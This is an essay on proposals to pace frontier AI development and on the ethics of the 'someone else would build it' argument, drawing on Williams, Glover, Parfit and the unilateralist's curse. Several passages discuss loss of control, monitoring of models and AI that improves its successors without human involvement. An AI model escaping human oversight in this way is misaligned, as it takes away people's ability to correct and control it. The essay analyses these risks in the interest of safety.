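OpenAI proposed shared standards on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, because even a perfectly aligned system could escape control if nobody could understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.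 OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI will publish its own figures, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from its internal code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently and that it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company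 that ignored it. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to pacing. Suleyman told Herrera that laboratories had discussed them for years but still had to find a neutral third party, decide what the work would involve, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators.

American antitrust law is another obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a pact to improve models more slowly could look like one even if every signer meant well. Herrera reports that AI executives have suggested a coordinated slowdown would need the government's consent. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". That weekend, President Trump dismissed the worries about AI as exaggerated, which made early consent look unlikely.

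Suleyman's request for disclosure to third parties is easier to reconcile with antitrust law, because each company would still decide for itself how fast to go. Companies that had promised to slow down if others did would at least find out whether the others had slowed down.

### Pressing for a law while competing

A law would not depend on companies trusting one another, and companies that obeyed it would need no pact. A company can ask for one without giving up its place, and this is Amodei's course. In June 2026 he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on modest measures such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data on jobs. These were "not enough", he said, but had seemed to be all that was possible. His November essay asks for much more, in five principles that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la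 IA de frontera* summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
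- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. If a company finished a much more capable model on 1 March, its researchers could use it for safety work at once, but could not use it to improve the next frontier model until the end of April at the earliest. The wait, which Amodei compares to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, would give people time to study each model before using it to build another.

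Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. At the illustrative rate, a two-month delay would remove about 0.8 points of risk. No American company would have to give up its place, since the rule would hold back all of them. Lifland favors a longer wait.

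They also disagree about how to enforce a slower pace. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, while Lifland's group prefers caps on the computing that companies use for AI research. A threshold applies directly to dangerous models, but a regulator has to judge whether safety has improved enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle disputes about that. Computing would be easier to measure, but a company that found a more efficient method would make more progress under the same cap.

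How much a speed limit achieves depends partly on how people learn about the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a cap on the pace of development that is adjusted as knowledge improves. In the model, developers learn both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass. Waiting teaches researchers little if they learn mostly by building larger systems, but it is more useful if they can learn a great deal from the models they already have, as Amodei believes.

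A company that competes while it lobbies keeps everything it has, but it also adds to the race until a law passes. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, so the September call for pacing had not stopped a major rival's launches. Competing also makes the lobbying look suspicious. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the debate over AI rules is public.

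The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against rules that burden the leading company most, such as a waiting period, because the company with the best model has the most to gain from using it in research. Compulsory testing might instead favour large companies that can afford the lawyers, as the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam complains. He also objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could block it.

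### Pausing first

The AI Futures Project proposes pausing before any of this and resuming slowly only if talks with China fail. Lifland argues that a pause would gain time and convince China that the United States was serious. In the trust dilemma described earlier, each country holds back only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same, and a visible American pause could make China think American restraint more likely.

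AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that it may be good to start with American regulation before seeking an international agreement. The group believes the US government could require companies to slow down now, with little preparation. A reader replied that no law gives anyone that power. If the reader is right, Congress would have to act first, and the plan would take longer than it sounds. Some members of Congress want a permanent limit instead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams.

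Amodei replies that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. That reason applies to a pause by Anthropic, or by the United States, while China carries on. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and doubts that China would push the frontier very far by itself. He also wants Amodei to answer the writer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party.

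Anthropic's argument for building frontier AI depends on whether a pause is infeasible or undesirable. If a pause is only infeasible, Anthropic is building because others will not stop, and it should want an agreement that stops everyone. If a pause would be undesirable even if everyone joined, which Mowshowitz presumes is Amodei's view, Anthropic's case for building does not depend on what less careful developers do.

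## Does "someone else would do it" justify doing it?

Even if a careless developer would take a careful company's place and leave the world in more danger, that does not by itself show that the careful company does nothing wrong by building AI. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined a similar inference in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973) through the story of George, a chemist.

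George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. Poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that he isn't keen on them either, but George's refusal won't make the job or the laboratory go away. If George refuses, the job will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older man admits in confidence that his alarm about this rival is partly why he made the offer. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

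Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for people's well-being. It implies that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would probably go more slowly. Williams thinks a utilitarian would find this answer obvious, while many other people would wonder whether it could be right at all.

Bernard Williams objects that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. It makes people responsible for anything they could have prevented, which he calls negative responsibility. George, the chemist in his example, would have to answer for his rival's zeal as if it were his own. George's opposition to the weapons may also be a commitment he has built his life around, but the utilitarian counts it as one satisfaction among many, and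 it is outweighed because of what another chemist happens to want. Williams thinks it absurd to expect a man to put aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans tip the utilitarian calculation against them. Doing so would cut him off from the source of his own actions, which is what Williams means by an attack on his integrity.

Williams accepts that it may sometimes be right to do something terrible to prevent something worse. In his other example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other himself. Williams thinks Jim would probably be right to accept, though not obviously so, whereas George should refuse. He suggests it may matter that the people Jim could save are real and in front of him, rather than hypothetical, in the future or elsewhere.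 A company that fears human extinction falls between the two cases, because the people at risk are real but the catastrophe is hypothetical.

### How far an AI company resembles George

Like George, Anthropic fears what it works on, expects a worse replacement and has a financial reason to say yes. The biggest difference is in how they affect the speed of the work. George would fill an existing post and keep a keener man out, while a frontier company adds a laboratory and has to work at least as hard as its rivals to stay in front. In the earlier calculation, George adds nothing to *d*, the extra risk from competing, while a leading company may add a lot. To resemble Anthropic, he would have to found a second weapons laboratory, hire the best chemists he could find and make discoveries that the first laboratory would hurry to match. He might still make the weapons less dangerous, but even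 a utilitarian would no longer find the answer obvious.

George also knows who will replace him, whereas a company has to guess. Williams considers whether George might set a bad precedent by taking the job, and dismisses the idea because George is obscure and few people would notice. But many people notice when a company that calls AI very dangerous builds it anyway, and some investors and scientists may conclude that building it is acceptable.

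The integrity objection doesn't show that Anthropic's founders should have refused to build AI. Amodei hopes AI will cure diseases, so building it carefully is one of his own commitments, whereas George wants nothing to do with weapons. The objection applies better to Anthropic's promises. The company dropped its pledge to pause because of what other developers intended to do, which is close to what Williams dislikes in the utilitarian's advice to George. A company can't lose integrity in quite his sense, but employees who joined because of the pledge might feel rivals had decided the matter for them.

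### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover defended a view closer to the utilitarian's in his 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His examples include a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons and the British government's sale of arms to South Africa. If the excuse justifies these acts, he observes, it is hard to find an evil act it wouldn't justify, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. He thinks the excuse is very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, even though most people don't take it seriously in the killer's or the gas chamber operator's case.

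Glover distinguishes the argument that someone else would do it from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, if a harm is a matter of degree and a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of it.

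The principle applies to companies that speed up AI. If five companies together bring dangerous systems forward by ten months, each is responsible for about two months, even if nobody could detect its share. But the principle does not refute the claim that someone else would do it, because if one bandit stayed at home and another man took his place, the villagers would lose just as many beans.

Glover thinks the better reply is to look at the side effects of taking the job. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which his replacement might never have done. Refusing on principle may make weapons research slightly less respectable, and it leaves him free to campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. If he accepts and works just hard enough to avoid dismissal, the pretence may spread to the rest of his life. Some of these effects can grow through what Glover calls spirals.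 When people lose confidence in a currency, for example, fewer of them buy it, which lowers confidence further.

Carlsmith worried about a similar side effect when he joined Anthropic. He feared that safety-minded people who work for AI companies lead others to trust those companies too much, and he published his doubts partly to limit this.

Side effects don't always defeat the excuse. Glover imagines a scientist with little influence, a large family and almost no chance of any job except one in weapons research. Glover thinks he should take it if the consequences favour doing so. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that evil may come into the world but not through me, because other people may suffer when one person refuses to take part. He also thinks we can admire people who refuse on principle and still believe they chose wrongly.

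On Glover's view, then, an AI company might be right to take part, but it would have to do much more to prove it than the poor, obscure scientist in his example. The company is famous, so its choices affect what others think acceptable, and it could do plenty of other things with its money and staff. Glover adds that when the excuse works, it may sometimes be better not to say so publicly. The notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), summarising this point, warn that people would use the idea to rationalise terrible behaviour. Anthropic publishes its argument, so careless companies can use it too.

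### Parfit and harms that people cause together

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, looked for a different answer in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his best-known examples, retold in the New Statesman, each of a thousand torturers increases the pain of all thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act harms nobody by itself. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), an article in *Utilitas*, examines this claim.

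Suppose two companies are about to release systems, either of which would be enough to cause the same disaster at the same moment. Each can truthfully say that the disaster would happen even if it held back. On Parfit's 1984 view, both may still act wrongly, because they cause the disaster together. If that view is right, it weakens the argument that a company may release a dangerous system because someone else would do so anyway.

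But Parfit changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that the mistake had been his own and that "we never need to appeal to these effects". The draft defends act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own consequences. On that view, what matters most for an AI company is again how much difference it makes itself. Someone who prefers Parfit's earlier view can say that the industry as a whole is doing wrong, but must still explain what one company should do if the others carry on.

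### Arms exports

Politicians have long used the same reasoning to defend arms exports. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls it the inconsequence argument. It holds that selling weapons to an oppressive regime can be permissible because the regime's victims are no worse off than they would have been without the sale. Christensen replies that the victims often are worse off.

The responsible-incumbent argument claims more than that someone else would do it. An arms exporter says that a regime would get similar weapons elsewhere, while a careful AI company says that the world would be in more danger without it. A closer comparison would be an exporter who promised to cut off spare parts if the regime's army fired on civilians, and expected other suppliers to impose no such condition. Those civilians might then be better off, but they would lose that benefit if the exporter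 dropped the condition as soon as a competitor offered better terms.

*Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, argues that exporters can be criticised for their intentions if they would sell whether or not the sale made a difference to innocent people. The same criticism could apply to an AI company that would still build AI if no careless rival existed. Amodei's objections to a pause suggest that Anthropic might.

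Some critics reject the whole approach. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* points out that almost anyone who worked in a death camp could have said that somebody else would have done the same. It concludes that arms dealing has to be justifiable in itself. This seems right about a guard whose replacement would do exactly the same work, but it is less persuasive when the replacement would kill more people, as Jim's case shows.

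### An excuse, a lesser evil or a duty

People who say that someone else would do it may be excusing the company, calling its participation the lesser evil, or claiming that it has a duty to take part. Each claim needs different support.

As an excuse, "someone else would do it" accepts that building the technology is wrong but claims that the company deserves less blame. The excuse requires that the replacement would do the same harm about as soon. It doesn't require the company to be careful, so a reckless developer with an equally reckless rival could use it too. But people don't usually accept this kind of excuse. For example, a burglar is no less guilty if another burglar was waiting outside.

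According to the lesser-evil argument, a company does nothing wrong by taking part if doing so lowers the total risk and it has no better option. The earlier calculation tests whether taking part lowers the risk, but it gives equal weight to harm the company causes and harm it prevents. People who agree with Williams that we are specially responsible for what we do ourselves might give more weight to the harm the company causes.

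In the earlier example, with 2 points of influence, the company's participation lowers the risk from rivals from 30 per cent to 22.4 per cent (0.8 × 28), a reduction of 7.6 points. Its own system adds 3 points (0.2 × 15), and its presence in the race adds *d*.

| Weight on harm the company causes | Highest *d* at which taking part is the lesser evil |
|---|---|
| The same as harm it prevents | 4.6 points |
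| One and a half times as much | 2.1 points |
| Twice as much | 0.8 points |
| Three times as much | None |

If the weight is above about two and a half times, taking part is never the lesser evil in this example, even if the company doesn't speed up the race at all. Williams would find such a weight crude, since he denies that we can deal with our deepest convictions just by adding them to the sum.

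The company might reply that *d* isn't its own doing, because rivals decide for themselves to hurry or cut corners. Williams gives this reply some support, since he says that Jim's refusal would not make the soldiers shoot. But rivals also decide for themselves whether to copy a company's safety measures, so a company that takes credit when they do should accept some responsibility when they hurry to match its models.

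The claim that a company has a duty to take part in building frontier AI is the hardest to support. It requires a strong form of negative responsibility, under which a company that stayed out would be answerable for whatever its replacement did. It also requires that no alternative would do as much good. Such a duty would require a company to keep building AI even at a loss, and safety researchers who stayed away might be doing wrong. Karnofsky doesn't go that far. He told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't think everyone who wants to work on AI safety should join Anthropic, and that many other organisations do amazing work.

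### People who have not agreed to the risk

In Williams's story, the captives and the other villagers understand the captain's offer and beg Jim to accept it. If he chose his victim at random, each captive's chance of dying would fall from certainty to one in twenty. This makes killing one of them much easier to defend. But nobody has asked the people AI might kill whether they want a careful company to take part.

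The company can argue that the people at risk would agree if they understood the choice. With a *d* of 3 points, everyone's risk in the example falls from 30 to 28.4 per cent. But the company would be relying on its own estimates, and people who could choose might prefer a third option, in which nobody builds dangerous AI. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without permission because the patient can't answer and may die before waking, whereas AI companies can ask the public for permission, at least through elected governments.

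The lack of consent doesn't mean that a company must leave, because leaving would expose the same people to a larger risk they hadn't accepted either. But it gives a company that relies on the lesser-evil claim a strong reason to support public decisions about how much risk is acceptable, and to obey if the decision is to stop.

Carlsmith holds a similar position. He thinks no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on every living person, and he supports efforts to prevent it. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would stop every company that now aims to build superintelligence, including Anthropic. But he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down by itself while others continue, though he thinks a time may come when it should. He wishes he were more confident that it would.

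### Joining, staying and resigning

Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at more than 10 per cent. He believes that Anthropic might cause the catastrophe, and that everyone who works there should face that possibility. But he doesn't think his decision depends on whether the company does more good than harm. He says that employees usually strengthen whatever their institution is doing, which is a reason to avoid a harmful one, but that some people, such as certain safety researchers, can still do good there. Someone who works only on safety may resemble George more than the company does, because that person may do little to speed up AI development.

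Some critics think it is inherently wrong for a company to care about winning the AI race. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that they treat AI like littering, which each person should avoid because the world would be better if everyone who reasoned that way avoided it. He accepts this rule for littering but says it doesn't fit AI, because many developers don't want to slow down and his own restraint would hardly affect what they do. He compares the situation to being attacked by tigers in the wilderness, where trying to kill them doesn't betray any agreement.

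The comparison leaves out bystanders. Someone who shoots at a tiger with a crowd behind it has to think about the crowd, and AI companies put everyone at risk. The comparison also fits less well than it did when Karnofsky spoke in July 2025, because the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft have both said since September 2026 that they favour pacing. If they mean it, some of Anthropic's rivals may be more like people who litter because others do. Karnofsky could reply that a few developers determined to race would be enough to defeat any attempt at restraint.

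Jacob Coxon had heard the argument about less careful rivals from his colleagues, but he still resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, though not fake. In his account, researchers see the danger and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also said private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful AI, which is an objection about consent as much as about risk.

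Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) puts his departure two months before that date. He therefore has less reason to exaggerate how powerful the company's AI is. Carlsmith accepted shares when he joined, but he acknowledged the conflict of interest and promised to keep the decision under review. Neither choice shows who is right about the risk, but it is easier to trust someone's judgment that building AI is the lesser evil if they don't profit from it.

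Coxon's resignation also had side effects of the kind Glover describes. Glover expected most refusals to pass unnoticed, unless the person refusing was as famous as Bertrand Russell. Coxon was not famous, but Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, counted more than 150 million views of his post within two days, and Hubinger's warning was a reply to it. But Coxon's job may go to someone less worried than he was, which is the older chemist's argument to George.

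Forlini complains that Coxon doesn't say what anyone should do about the danger. On Williams's view, this doesn't count against Coxon's decision to leave, because George can refuse the job without having a plan to abolish chemical weapons. On Glover's view, the omission matters more, because whether Coxon was right to leave depends partly on whether he can do more good outside the industry than he did inside it.

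## Can any company use the argument?

Coxon's colleagues stayed at Anthropic because they believed that a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Researchers at OpenAI, Google or xAI can believe the same about Anthropic. A company's leaders need only think that they are careful and their rivals are not, and few people think the opposite. Critics therefore object that any developer can use the responsible-incumbent argument to justify its work. If so, the argument can't help the public decide who should build AI.

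### What the founders of rival laboratories said

Sam Altman made a version of the argument before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the correspondence. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed.

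Musk's fear was largely about power. In February 2016 he wrote that a win for DeepMind would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Tom's Hardware reports that he also worried that Demis Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. Testifying in the lawsuit ten years later, he put more weight on Google's attitude to risk. Fortune (2026) reports that he told the jury OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life.

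OpenAI immediately made the competition fiercer. Musk wanted its founders to announce $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million so they wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to everyone joining, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each.

Five years later, OpenAI became the rival that a more careful company had to beat. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in December 2020, according to d'Ancona (2026) in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, finds both the responsible-incumbent argument and the race to the top in their founding thesis. One launch announcement was milder, inviting applicants to combine safety research with building larger models and mentioning no rival, according to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post critical of the company.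 By 2026, Jasmine Sun of the New York Times described Amodei as convinced that human survival depends on his company building superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors such as OpenAI and the Chinese government, in a passage reprinted in The Week's *Anthropic: The 'responsible' AI company?*.

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That July he launched xAI. He said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. He also said he wanted to understand the universe, a reason unrelated to rivals. So xAI, which scores far worse than Anthropic on safety, began with much the same reasoning as Anthropic.

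The older companies have mostly given other reasons for building AI. DeepMind was founded in 2010, when it had few rivals to get ahead of. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta wanted to give each person a "personal superintelligence", and contrasted this with companies that would direct the technology centrally. He was claiming better aims than his rivals, but he did not say that Meta was building AI because someone careless otherwise would. The mission stated in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) is to build customers "the very best models in the world". New laboratories make the argument most readily, perhaps because their founders have to explain why the world needs another one.

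### When each company calls the other worse

One version of the objection is that the argument is indexical, meaning that its truth depends on who makes it. "I am the tallest person in this room" is also indexical. If five people say it, at least four are probably wrong, but that is no evidence against the claim of the tallest person. Similarly, Anthropic's claim to be more careful than OpenAI does not become false because Altman could say the reverse.

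If two companies each claim that the other's AI is more likely to kill everyone, at least one of them is mistaken. If they disagree about who should hold power, neither has to be wrong. A Chinese laboratory could want China to reach powerful AI first as sincerely as Amodei wants a democracy to. Musk's original fear of DeepMind was largely about who would hold power. Anyone with a strong view about how the world should be run can therefore use the part of the argument that rests on fear of a rival's success.

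A company also doesn't have to be the most careful developer to use the argument. In a field of five, every developer except the least careful can truthfully point to a less careful one. But the replacement premise already excludes some developers, since a company can't defend itself by pointing to a laboratory that would gain nothing from its departure.

### Companies that judge themselves

Another version of the objection is that companies vouch for their own carefulness. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that OpenAI's recruits were dismissing DeepMind's offers because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI had no safety record yet, so the recruits were judging it by its intentions.

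Outsiders could not fully judge even those. Musk and Altman had drafted opening paragraphs for the launch that promised to spread AI technology as broadly as possible. Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent warned Musk that openness might be dangerous, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Greg Brockman drafted a similar answer for a magazine's fact-checker that March, so the founders did not keep this view private for long. But anyone who had trusted OpenAI because of its openness would have been relying on something its founders already expected to limit.

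In November 2026, executives at Anthropic's rivals were still presenting themselves as safety-minded. Within ten days, Altman said that a life like a pampered Labrador's, with machines in charge of the future, would be a terrible thing to sell, and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain* (2026) reports both remarks. Amodei answered that some rival executives "repeat slogans" about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. A reader could not tell from these statements alone who was right.

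Employees are not much better placed to judge. A former Anthropic employee told the Washington Post that many colleagues think it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. D'Ancona calls the company's story one of "hubris presenting itself as morality". Even without hubris, a company's judgment of itself would be unreliable, because people who think it is reckless rarely apply to work there.

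Independent ratings would help only in comparing companies with one another. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that "the more cautious companies today are still reckless". Yudkowsky and Soares think that no team using current methods could build superintelligence without a catastrophe. If they are right, *a* and *b* in the earlier calculation are both close to 100 per cent, and even the most careful company would remove almost no risk by winning.

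### When every company acts on it

The most damaging version of the objection is that the argument defeats itself when everybody acts on it. Suppose a single developer is building powerful AI, with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four more companies join, each believing that its own AI would carry a 15 per cent risk and that it has a 20 per cent chance of being first. Each also adds 2 percentage points of risk for everyone by making the race more crowded.

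By the earlier inequality, each newcomer expects to remove 0.2 × 15, or 3 points of risk, and to add 2, for a net reduction of 1 point. But suppose all five companies in fact carry the same 30 per cent risk. Then it makes no difference who wins, and the total risk is 30 + 4 × 2, or 38 per cent. The four newcomers have together raised the risk by 8 points, though each expected to lower it.

The newcomers in this example are wrong about themselves, but honest and accurate newcomers can also overcrowd the race. Suppose each of the four really does carry a 15 per cent risk, and every company in the race is equally likely to be first.

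| Developers in the race | Average risk from the winner | Risk added by crowding | Total risk | Change made by the latest entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original one | 30 | 0 | 30 | |
| Two | 22.5 | 2 | 24.5 | −5.5 |
| Three | 20 | 4 | 24 | −0.5 |
| Four | 18.75 | 6 | 24.75 | +0.75 |
| Five | 18 | 8 | 26 | +1.25 |

The first careful newcomer does a great deal of good, and the second does a little. Each one after that makes things worse, because it mostly displaces companies as careful as itself while still adding to the competition. Its founders would miss this if they compared their company with the original developer, as founders tend to do when they name the rival who worries them most. They should compare it with the average of the companies already racing, which now include Anthropic.

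### The unilateralist's curse

The error in the first example is a case of what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, they consider several people who all want only the common good and can each take some step alone. Each estimates whether the step would help, with some random error. If the step is harmful, the person who takes it will be the one who most overestimated its benefit. The more people who are able to act, the more likely it is that one of them will get it badly wrong.

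Suppose that one more frontier laboratory would raise the risk by 1 point whoever ran it, and that several groups are thinking of founding one. Each group's estimate of this effect is correct on average but has a standard deviation of 1 point. Any single group then has a 16 per cent chance of concluding that its laboratory would lower the risk. With four groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50 per cent. With twenty, it is 97 per cent. These chances do not depend on any group being selfish.

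One historical case that Bostrom and colleagues discuss is unusually close to the AI companies' reasoning. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he had decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In the terms used here, he had come to doubt both the replacement premise and the care premise. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to tell whether Rotblat's original decision was a mistake.

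Their remedy is a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to assume that everyone else has considered the same choice and decided against it, and then ask how much to trust one's own estimate. In their example, the true effects and the errors in people's estimates both vary by one unit. If only one person is able to act, that person should go ahead whenever the estimate is positive. Each of two people should require an estimate of at least 0.54 units, and each of four should require at least one unit. If a unit were one point of risk, the four newcomers in the earlier example, each expecting to remove 1 point, would only just meet the threshold.

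The model does not fit the AI companies exactly. In the model, the step has the same value whoever takes it, but the responsible-incumbent argument is that it matters who the developer is. A company that really is much safer than the others should not give up just because it would be wrong for the others to build. However, its founders would feel equally confident if they had overestimated themselves.

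The curse also affects attempts at restraint. Bostrom and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to joint efforts that any one person can spoil. If a pause needed five companies and each had a 16 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to carry on, the pause would fail more often than not.

A reply called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the remedy, pointing out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support conformity.

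### An argument that others misuse

Defenders of Anthropic can accept all of this and still say that the argument is sound for their company. Governments often claim self-defence falsely, but the claim is sometimes true. If scrupulous developers stay out of frontier AI because unscrupulous ones make the same argument, only unscrupulous developers will build it.

The numbers support this reply up to a point. Suppose three of the four newcomers carry a 30 per cent risk and will join whatever happens, while the fourth really does carry 15 per cent. If the fourth stays out, the total risk is 30 + 3 × 2, or 36 per cent. If it joins, the total is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 30 + 8, or 35 per cent. Joining lowers the risk by one percentage point, as the fourth company expected, even though its rivals are wrong about their own risk.

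The gain disappears if the careful company's example encourages one more careless developer to join the race. Six companies would then have equal chances of being first, and the total would be 37.5 per cent, higher than if the careful company had never joined. A company that announces its reasons publicly, as Anthropic does, therefore has to account for others who will use the same reasons.

Abstaining from part of the business has had mixed results. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes, OpenAI took the work, as d'Ancona reports. The replacement premise predicts this. But some ChatGPT users cancelled their subscriptions in protest, and Claude rose to the top of the app rankings.

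### Conditions that would narrow the licence

Since some companies might use the argument correctly, the useful question is how outsiders could recognise them. Five conditions would exclude most of the others:

1. People outside the company have evidence that it is safer than the developers likely to replace it.
2. The company has a condition for stopping that outsiders can verify.
3. It supports rules that would bind itself as well as its rivals.
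4. It takes no larger part in the race than its safety aims need.
5. It has no serious alternative that would do as much good.

Outside evidence removes the need to trust a company's view of itself. A stopping condition and binding rules protect the public if the company becomes less careful after joining. Limits on its role and a check of its alternatives keep too many careful companies from joining the race. The comparison below is based on both companies' public records up to early December 2026 and gives more weight to what they have done than to what they have promised.

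**Outside evidence.** Anthropic narrowly meets this condition, since independent ratings put it only a little ahead of OpenAI. Microsoft does not meet it, because no rating shows that it is safer than the companies most likely to gain from its absence. Microsoft's most precise comparison with a competitor is about capability. Suleyman told staff in October that its new base model, MAI-Base-2, outperformed the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after training with a quarter of the computing power, according to the Chinese report *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (凤凰网, 2026). The comparison relied partly on private tests that outsiders can't repeat.

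**A verifiable stopping condition.** Neither company has a stopping condition with a measurable trigger and an outsider with enough access to see when the company had reached it. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, and Amodei's remaining condition depends on what he believes about safety. Recursive self-improvement would be an obvious trigger, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that it might increase the risk of losing control. Tahiti Infos reports that Amodei said in November it would not be safe to let Claude build its successors alone, but he has still not named a limit. Anthropic's 14-day wait is closer to a stopping condition, but it only delays the work. Suleyman's rule has no published test.

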